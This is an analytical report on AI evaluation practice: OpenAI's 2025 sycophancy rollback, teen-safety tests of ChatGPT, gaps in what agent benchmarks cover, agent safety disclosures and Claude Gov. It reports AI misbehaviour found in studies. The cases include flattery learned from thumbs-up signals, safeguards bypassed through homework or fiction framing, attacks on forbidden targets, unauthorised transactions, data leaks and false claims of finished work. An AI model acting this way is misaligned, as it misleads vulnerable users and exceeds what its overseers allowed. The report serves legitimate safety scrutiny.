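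### How the update learned to flatter

Most of the details come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company repeats the post-training, often combining many small changes that it first tested separately.

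Like InstructGPT's training, this training includes reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's scores came mainly from one reward model trained on labellers' rankings, but by 2025 OpenAI was combining several reward signals, based on factors such as whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI thinks this signal, combined with changes involving newer data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations), weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

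Two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. In an invented example, someone describes a risky plan, and ChatGPT can answer honestly or with flattery. The main signal scores the honest answer 8 and the flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal scores them 4 and 9. One change makes the thumbs signal 30% of the total. The other raises the flattering answer's main score from 5 to 6, perhaps because the answer now mentions details the user once shared.

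| Version | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2 |
| Higher main score only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Both changes | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9 |

Training would favour honesty if only one of the changes were made, but flattery if both were. OpenAI did not include the real weights in its explanation, which it called an early assessment.

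The people who give thumbs ratings also differ from the labellers who ranked answers. The labellers followed written instructions and had no personal stake in the answer, whereas a ChatGPT user who asks whether to confront a boss has a large stake and may rate the advice before finding out whether it was any good. OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Researchers had already seen people reward flattery. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study that found that models of human preferences often favoured a persuasive sycophantic answer over a more accurate one.

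### Four reviews and a decision to launch

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it to everyone:

| Review | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of test items for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model seemed to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some staff felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
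| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| User trial | How a small number of users reacted to the new version | The users seemed to like it |

The user trial was unlikely to expose the fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. If flattery won approval in training, it would probably win approval in the trial too, and the result would look like a success.

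The safety tests covered part of personal advice, since they included questions about suicide and health. But the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a crime. A person who wants ChatGPT to praise a bad decision isn't malicious. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, though more to track progress than to block a launch, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

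The staff who talked to the model came closest to finding its sycophancy. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the good results from its test sets and user trial over a vague warning from a few experts, and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

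### Why a known risk did not count

OpenAI had already prohibited sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks.

OpenAI's explanation is partly about intended use. The company wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. This explains the missing test reasonably well, but it explains the launch less well, because OpenAI went ahead based on users' approval despite its testers' warning.

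The difficulty of measuring sycophancy explains little about why OpenAI did not test for it. As Georgetown Law points out, public test sets existed. Running them would have taken little effort, though they might not have caught the reply about radio signals. OpenAI probably chose to prioritise severe harms. It says it tested extensively for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but reviewed general behaviour less formally.

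Haste may have contributed too. Georgetown Law cites a *Financial Times* report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. OpenAI's account, written after a public embarrassment, doesn't discuss this. The company would have found it easier to admit overlooking a growing use than hurrying a release.

### A small share of a very large number

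By the usual count, personal advice was a small part of ChatGPT use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a team that included OpenAI researchers, used software to sort a sample of conversations by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT*. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* gives the sample as 1.5 million queries, all from the Free, Plus and Pro versions. According to Silicon Canals, the conversations ran from about May 2024 to June 2025, a period that includes the April update.

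Non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of all ChatGPT messages. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that 4.2% of messages were about programming and 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection. It cites the 1.9% figure as evidence that most people don't treat ChatGPT as a therapist or companion.

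Of the 2.5 billion messages sent to ChatGPT each day, 1.9% are about relationships or personal matters. That is 47.5 million messages a day, or more than 330 million a week. If everyone who wrote about these subjects sent 20 such messages a week, they would number about 17 million. The 20 is a guess, and fewer messages each would mean more people.

The 1.9% probably also leaves out much personal advice, because questions about how to lose weight or whether to leave a job may be classed as practical guidance. But the 4.2% for programming may understate how important code is to OpenAI, because the sample excludes people who use its models through other companies' products.

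Testing each use in proportion to its share of messages would not have protected these users. Relationships and personal reflection would have a weight of about 0.02, far below the 0.17 that personal advice needed to change the outcome of the hypothetical release decision. A minimum score for personal advice could have protected them better. The staff who approved the April update may not have had the usage figures, which OpenAI's researchers published in September 2025, but the company hardly needed exact shares to set a minimum.

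### Advice that is safe for one person and not for another

A minimum score requires a test, and good tests of personal advice are hard to design. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The model recommends a moderate cut in calories and regular exercise. This advice is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but could be dangerous for an isolated 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

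To measure the difference, they put questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts, to three leading models. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of users who were more or less vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness or isolation. Another model then scored the same answers for safety, both with and without a profile of the user. On its scale from 1 to 7, a score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". GPT-5's answers received these averages:

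| Profile shown to the grader | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the same pattern. A test without profiles was therefore slightly too strict for people in secure circumstances and much too lenient for the most vulnerable.

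A model can't allow for facts nobody has told it, but the gap did not fully close when Kempermann and colleagues added the details that users said they would disclose or, separately, the details that professionals considered relevant to safety. The exact scores deserve some caution, because a model did the grading and the researchers did not systematically check its judgements against human experts'. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it makes testing laborious, since a developer has to grade each answer for several kinds of people.

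### New tests and a version for teenagers

After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now stop a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or testers' impressions. Under that rule, the testers' unease might have stopped the update.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for new models would also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI publishes system cards for its big launches, which report a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards at release. It promised to explain known limitations for smaller updates like the one in April.

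These tests came after both OpenAI's recognition of personal advice as an important use and its embarrassment in April, so their timing can't show which prompted them. Outsiders also had trouble checking OpenAI's promises. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had not disclosed which benchmarks it used to decide on a release and had not arranged independent verification of its fixes.

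OpenAI then began to plan explicitly for teenage users. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in January 2026 it said it would estimate users' ages and automatically give children a different experience. Notes of an OpenAI talk from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union site, list the company's commitments to users under 18, which include encouraging offline relationships and putting safety first even when it conflicts with other goals.

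On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a collection of settings, instructions, automatic filters and interface features. ChatGPT turns them on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to someone aged 13 to 17. Teenagers can't switch off the filter for sensitive content, and the system may remind them to take a break. Parents who link their accounts can receive alerts in some high-risk situations, and OpenAI said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. The company also said that ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings or encourage emotional dependence, which in April 2025 had still been a research topic with no influence on releases.

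### The Common Sense Media tests

The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children. Its funders include makers of some of the products it tests, though it says they have no influence over its results. It tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, before the launch, and repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account afterward. The two rounds totaled more than 4,000 prompts.

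Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports that it generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The main trouble was with getting help to someone in danger. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writing for the institute, compares the answers to prompts that its clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource:

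| ChatGPT's answer | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |

ChatGPT also encouraged teenagers more often than before to talk to a trusted adult, so its advice did not get worse in every respect. By the institute's count, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made. The institute must be counting other kinds of referral besides hotlines, because otherwise the share would be far higher.

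According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), psychiatrists had judged 251 prompts to need a crisis resource. If both rounds used all 251, the number of answers naming a hotline fell from about 83 to 58, which is unlikely to be chance alone. The institute treats the launch as a natural experiment, but the cause is less certain because OpenAI updates its models often, and another change during those weeks could have had the same effect.

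OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data show that hotline information appeared more often for users under 18 during the period. This doesn't necessarily contradict the institute's result. If more teenagers discussed a crisis with ChatGPT, the number of hotline messages could rise while the share of crises that prompted one fell. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing that share.

The two sides also disagree about alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. The institute received four alerts in its broader testing, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. It concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

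OpenAI replied that much of this testing happened before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours because the company checks that it has the right parent. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That doesn't settle the matter, because "several hours" could easily mean more than three, though Fowler writes that other failures came well after the delay. Once accounts are linked, OpenAI aims to send an alert in less than an hour. Even if the linking delay explains every missed alert, a parent who sets up the controls during a crisis might not get a warning that evening.

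A teenager can also avoid the protections by registering as an adult, an obvious case of foreseeable misuse. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts. The prompts mentioned topics such as puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that the user was 13. ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that its system deliberately relies on several signals, can take up to two weeks and adds weaker protections in the meantime. The test ended before the two weeks were up, but that is a long time for a 13-year-old to use the adult version.

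Intended use doesn't explain these results well, because OpenAI had designed and advertised the product for teenagers. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, blamed a lack of engineering work behind the announcement. OpenAI says the tests don't reflect how its safeguards work in practice.

### The test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) also tested ChatGPT and published its report, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) uses "Hate" in the group's name, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which is based on the group's own press release, uses "Harm". The initials and the report are the same, and the group itself used "Hate" in October, so it has apparently changed its name.

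CCDH campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that CCDH's founder, Imran Ahmed, testified for AI safety measures before the New York City Council, and that the group asks supporters to fund its research through donations. *Media Monitor* also says that CCDH's earlier research is helping Oregon, which sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children. A bad result for ChatGPT therefore helps CCDH's cause, which is a good reason to look closely at what the group counted.

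The researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the United Kingdom, Ireland, the United States and Canada. They sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse, and rated 41% of the answers harmful. When an answer was not harmful, they tried to get around the safeguards, for example by presenting the request as homework or fiction. The harmful share then rose to 82%. If both percentages refer to the same 120 prompts, these attempts succeeded for about 49 of the 71 prompts that had not produced a harmful answer at first, or 69%.

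CCDH defined harm broadly, counting any answer that gave instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable harmful behaviour, or that made such behaviour seem normal. An answer containing such material counted even if it also included warnings. When asked for extremely low-calorie menus, ChatGPT said it could not write them and then offered hypothetical examples, including one for a day with no calories. It is hard to dispute that this answer was harmful, but the same definition could also cover a factual answer with a clear warning.

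Common Sense Media's testers found that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Their findings probably differ from CCDH's largely because they checked for such instructions, while CCDH also counted other enabling information and tried to defeat the safeguards. Determined teenagers might well try the homework excuse too, so the 82% figure is relevant to them, but neither test estimates how often ordinary teenagers receive a harmful answer.

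CCDH's earlier work doesn't establish a trend either. In August 2025, the group classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, and OpenAI replied that its work on the problem was ongoing. A fair comparison with the lower 41% from 2026 would need the same prompts and grading, as in the two rounds that Common Sense Media ran.

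CCDH linked each account to a parent's account in the same country. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none. All three alerts were about suicide or self-harm. No parent received an alert about the conversations on eating disorders, although OpenAI had said in August that it was adding such alerts.

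## Coding agents and the kinds of work that benchmarks leave out

Programming made up only 4.2% of the messages in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, but AI developers have made it one of their main target tasks, unlike personal advice, which OpenAI neglected. Much of the effort now goes into coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line.

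Besides writing code, agents can draft contracts, update sales records and plan projects. Public agent benchmarks contain far fewer of these tasks than coding tasks, and the companies that sell agents for office work publish little about the agents' safety.

### Why developers chose programming

AI companies feature programming prominently in their advertising. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists coding before finance and the sciences among the model's strengths. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the best model for software engineering to date". These are advertisements, so they are better evidence of what a company hopes to sell than of how it decided what to train.

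Programmers can also be worth much more to a company than their share of messages suggests. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. At those prices, a hypothetical coding agent that reads 2 million tokens of a customer's software and writes 200,000 would cost the customer $24. A question about a difficult boss, with 500 tokens in each direction, would cost 2.4 cents, a thousandth as much.

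Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, found that the most frequent kinds of work in Anthropic's usage figures for January 2026 were modifying software to improve its performance and tutoring students. But training partly determines how people use a model, since they bring it the work it already does well.

Code is also easy to check. A computer can run it against a set of tests, and developers can use the result both as a benchmark score and as a reward signal in training. The Apertus team had not yet used this kind of training when the first version of Apertus did poorly at maths and coding.

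AI companies write a lot of software themselves, so better coding can speed up work on their next model, while better legal drafting mostly helps customers. Anthropic says the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safety test based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex.

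### Matching benchmark tasks to occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work people do. Each benchmark had to place the agent in an interactive environment, such as a browser or a desktop, and include at least some tasks that people do at work. The data on people's work came from O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations.

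They organised O*NET in two ways. One divides work into 23 fields, such as management or law, and then into occupations and their tasks. The other divides it into 41 skills, such as getting information or working with computers. They gave GPT-5 the text of a benchmark task and asked it to pick every field and skill the task involved.

GPT-5 read a sample of 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, about 14%. Some benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, so Wang and colleagues drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little new information. The software-engineering benchmarks account for 34% of all the tasks but only 25% of the sample, so the sample probably understates the emphasis on programming.

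GPT-5 found a valid field for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. People then checked some of its choices, but the paper gives two different descriptions of the check. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% on fields and 89.3% on skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of fields and 93% of skills. Accuracy is around 90% in both descriptions, but the reviewers were grading GPT-5's answers rather than choosing fields from scratch, which makes agreement more likely.

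Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media because of its subject, or as computing because it requires programming. Errors like this could noticeably change the figure for a small field, but they are unlikely to explain why computing dominates.

Wang and colleagues calculate coverage as

(number of different fields or skills that at least one task matches) ÷ (number of fields or skills in the list).

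Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 fields (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). A field counts as covered if even one task matches it, so coverage can be high even when some covered fields are neglected, as in the invented release decision. To measure emphasis, Wang and colleagues also counted the examples in each field.

### Which work the benchmarks leave out

Computing and mathematics, mostly programming, take up far more of the examples than any other field but account for only 7.6% of US employment. Wan and colleagues cite the same study for different figures, 39.7% of benchmarking effort and 3.5% of jobs. The two employment figures may cover different things, such as all jobs and only computer-based work. With either figure, the field's share of benchmarking effort is more than five times its share of employment.

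Other fields that also rely heavily on computers get very little:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues calculate these shares out of 19,179 examples, which is more than the number of tasks in their sample, presumably because they count a task once for each field it matches. If so, all 43 benchmarks together contain only about 58 matches with legal work and about 270 with management.

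The 88% for management probably overstates how much of a manager's job an agent could do. A language model labelled each O*NET task as digital or physical from a short description. A manager may write a staff appraisal on a computer, but much of the difficulty is in the conversations before and after it. The benchmarks hardly test such conversations or other interaction with people, though most jobs involve it. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how important the skill is to it.

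Personal care, such as looking after children or helping elderly people wash and dress, is also poorly represented. This gap is less surprising, because much of the work is physical and the study deals mainly with agents that operate computers. Wang and colleagues added two robotics benchmarks but found that many others test only simple movements, such as grasping an object.

The tasks outside programming also tend to be simpler. Wang and colleagues broke records of agents' work into steps and found that hardly any tasks took more than six steps in most fields, the exceptions being computing, business and office work. Implementing a machine-learning algorithm, by comparison, took 14. A good score in one of the other fields may therefore be little evidence that an agent can handle longer jobs.

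### Benchmarks for other work

Several newer benchmarks are designed to test work beyond programming. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of them, and *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Source of the tasks | Best score at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations | Experts in each occupation | 74% (February 2026) |
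| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Experts in the three professions | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Multimedia work such as animation and product design | Real projects by freelancers | 4% (February 2026) |
| JobBench | 35 occupations | Duties that workers would like to hand over | 45.9% (May 2026) |

The scores are not comparable. On GDPval, 74% means that human experts rated the model's work at least as good as a professional's in 74% of comparisons. On JobBench, a language model checks an answer against chains of criteria, and the agent earns a chain's points only if it meets every criterion in the chain. Newer models have since come out.

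OpenAI built GDPval around the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Within them, it chose occupations that people do largely on computers, favouring those with the largest total pay. Li and colleagues object that this approach treats agents as replacements for workers. They started instead from a survey that asked more than 1,500 workers which of their duties they would like an agent to take over.

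The two approaches produce different tests for the same job. GDPval gives an agent a packet of source material and asks it to edit a reporter's story. Reporters in the survey most wanted help with checking facts, so a JobBench task has the agent compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance and identify communities at risk. A developer who trained a model for the GDPval task might make it better at work that reporters would rather do themselves.

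Economic and practical considerations still shaped JobBench. Li and colleagues took the occupations that workers wanted help with, ranked them by total wages, and dropped duties that an agent couldn't do digitally or that would be hard to evaluate. The Remote Labor Index similarly includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent receives one set of instructions and hands in one result. A real client would answer questions and change their mind.

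Wan and colleagues tried to cover every occupation in O*NET. They searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for examples of 2,087 work activities and found enough for 143 of them, or 6.9%. A wider and much more expensive search might have reached 38.6%. For the rest, they had GPT-5-mini play a worker and generated requests from its answers, with another check for realism.

The test questions cover all 2,087 activities, but the results cover only 163 of them, about 8%. Those results come from 143 benchmarks based on real conversations and 40 based on generated ones, 20 of which dealt with activities already in the first group. Further tests covered 43 of GDPval's occupations.

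They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, and GDPval's more than $500,000. They acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better, because those tasks are closer to finished pieces of work and test what agents can do with tools. But the cheaper method can help show where a more expensive test might be worth building, and it can cover uses that don't exist yet. Claude was little used for 79% of the tasks on which Wan and colleagues predicted that a chatbot would save substantial time, so a developer who tested only current uses would miss most of those tasks.

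### Convenience or commercial choice

Wang and colleagues attribute the focus on programming mainly to "methodological convenience". Researchers prefer tasks that they can describe in a few sentences and that a computer can grade. If they chose tasks by economic value, one would expect many more tests of management, where total pay is high.

Total pay in a field is a poor measure of what an AI company can earn there, which weakens that argument. Managers collectively earn a lot, but they won't necessarily pay for an agent to manage. Programmers already pay for agents, so a company that followed customer demand would also concentrate on code, and the data would look much the same.

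GDPval is better evidence that commercial choice affects which benchmarks companies build. OpenAI wanted to know how its models performed at office work, so it paid for a difficult and expensive test in which human experts compared the results. The lower cost of automatic marking therefore can't explain why OpenAI built it.

Law is better evidence that benchmarks favor work that is convenient to test. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra with praise from Harvey, a legal AI company, for the model's work on complex legal tasks, so there is clearly a market. Yet legal work makes up only 0.3% of the examples in agent benchmarks. Public tests of legal work are hard to build and grade because lawyers' files are confidential and two good lawyers may disagree about what a contract should say.

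Some of the gap also comes from how agent benchmarks are defined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists two legal benchmarks, CaseLaw and LegalBench, in a different section from its agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues left out single-step tests, which they acknowledge are already plentiful in many neglected fields. Companies may also have private tests that no public count can include.

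I think the large developers focus on programming more for commercial reasons than for convenience, and that the reverse is true of academics. A university group building a benchmark has no coding customers, but it has a small budget and needs results that other researchers can reproduce. The large developers can then use its benchmark without paying to build one, which gives them another reason to work on programming.

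### Whether coding skill carries over

The neglect of other work would matter less if agents that are good at coding were also good at everything else people do on a computer. This is plausible, because agents can write programs to search documents, fill in spreadsheets or compare prices. Wang and colleagues accept that better software engineering could speed up work in many fields. Brand and Burnham suspect that agents would do better on banking, consulting and legal tasks with a coding tool such as Claude Code than with the 79 special tools that APEX-Agents provides.

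JobBench offers some evidence that coding tools can handle other work. Li and colleagues ran the same models in several scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% in Codex but 33.1% in OpenClaw, a more general assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% in Claude Code and 30.6% in OpenClaw, though Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in both. But the coding tools' advantage may come from each company's tool suiting its own models rather than from anything about code.

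Training a model specially for coding can make it worse at professional work more broadly. In Codex, GPT-5.2 scored 34.3% on JobBench, while its coding variant, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 26.0%. The variant scored lower in business and finance (19.0% vs. 30.1%), but also in computing and mathematics (24.1% vs. 31.6%), so unfamiliar professions were probably not the only problem. The variant may have been worse at comparing long documents, which JobBench requires in every field. The next coding variant, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 33.7%, so the loss isn't inevitable.

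Wan and colleagues found that models ranked in a similar order across different kinds of work. They compared rankings on 20 activities that were common enough in real conversations to test and on 20 that were not, and the average rank correlation was 0.86. These rankings can help someone choose between models, but the best model for a neglected job may still not be good enough to do it. The study also tested single chatbot answers, which leave out the many-step work that distinguishes an agent.

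In JobBench, the five highest-scoring combinations of model and scaffold all had their lowest scores on management tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 38.8% on management and 45.9% overall. The management tasks may simply be harder, but there is little sign that progress in coding has removed the need to test management separately.

### Safety tests for coding and office agents

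A useful agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting files or sending money, so developers also test how it behaves. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports tests for several kinds of misuse, including malicious coding and computer use, influence operations that an agent runs by itself, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping an agent will read and obey them.

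An earlier Anthropic card had similar headings and covered malicious coding, misuse of Claude Code and malicious computer use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for version 5.2 again has sections on influence campaigns and prompt injection. Computer use can include any kind of office work, but none of these headings is specific to management, law or personal care.

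OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also has many tests based on coding. One measures how often the model falsely reports that it has finished or checked its code. Another gives it extremely difficult hacking exercises and leaves an easier, forbidden target within reach. OpenAI developed this test after the Hugging Face incident, in which such exercises were central. In the hardest cases, Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 55.4% of the time.

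The same card goes further into office work. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with software for messaging, email, browsing, project management and sales. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to ask the user first. The table shows how often the models did something they shouldn't have:

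| Result | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted result | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Users get the policy by default. It made a large difference to Sol but a much smaller one to Astra, whose training had already removed most of the unwanted results. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks.

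Some of this applies to managers, who use email and project software all day, and a law firm would also want an agent that doesn't leak data. But the tests measure whether an agent exceeds its authority. A legal agent could stay within its permissions and still miss a filing deadline or misread a contract, and an agent that schedules home carers could likewise leave a frail person without a visit. OpenAI names no application specific to legal or care work in its description of these tests.

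Intended use explains OpenAI's office tests fairly well, since the company sells agents for that work. The reason OpenAI and Anthropic both test malicious coding is less clear. They may do so because programming is a main intended use, but a company that cared only about the most severe harms would run the same tests, since a model that writes good code can also help with serious cyberattacks. Anthropic also tests influence operations, which are clearly not an intended use, and this suggests that severity matters as well.

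Benchmarks of professional work rarely test safety. *ShellBench* (2026) reviews seven of them, including GDPval and APEX-Agents, and finds that only AutomationBench has a safety component. AutomationBench has 600 business workflows in 47 simulated applications, with company rules that the agent has to follow and misleading records. A program checks the final state of the applications. At least some safety tests for office work can therefore be graded automatically, as code can, so difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to leave them all out.

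### What agent makers disclose

The large AI companies are unusual in publishing any safety results for their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The makers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and no information was available about outside testing for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, but often no safety evaluation.

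Of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model can't fully replace one for the agent, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, and found all eight only for Claude Code. Its focus on coding may not explain this, since it also comes from a large AI company that publishes a lot about safety in general.

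Agents for business work had the largest gaps:

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 13 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Chat agents, including Claude Code | 12 | 44% |

The business platforms automate work in areas such as sales, customer support and human resources, which are among the uses where coding benchmarks give buyers the least information. Their makers mostly describe safety in terms of data security and compliance with standards. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results.

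Missing information doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues used public sources and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also excludes agents that can do only one kind of work, such as legal analysis, so it can't show whether the makers of specialised legal agents disclose more.

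Business platforms also make testing harder by dividing responsibility. HubSpot's customers decide what a Breeze agent will do and whether it needs approval before it acts. Approval is the default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers, who know their own use, can't inspect the underlying OpenAI model.

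## Models for government and military buyers

A government can ask for a different model, whereas HubSpot's customers decide what their agents do but have to accept the underlying model as it is. US defence and intelligence agencies asked Anthropic for one, and in 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought the company in court over two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. The lawsuits and a news outlet's public-records case revealed details of contracts and safeguards that companies rarely publish.

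### How Claude Gov differs from Claude

American security agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use the models for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking or get early warning of military activity. It kept its rules against the design or use of weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

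In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built only for national security customers. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), published by Nextgov/FCW, cites a source who said the models can run in top-secret settings. Anthropic said it had used these customers' feedback to make the models better at understanding defence documents, cybersecurity data and certain languages, and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This change suits the intended users, because intelligence analysts read secret documents as part of their job, whereas someone who pastes one into a public chatbot may have stolen it.

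The most detailed public comparison with ordinary Claude comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the later dispute. Combined with Anthropic's announcement, it gives this picture:

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Aims to make the model follow human values and intentions | Refuses less with classified material |
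| Monitoring | Can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | General restrictions | Fewer restrictions, with offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection allowed |

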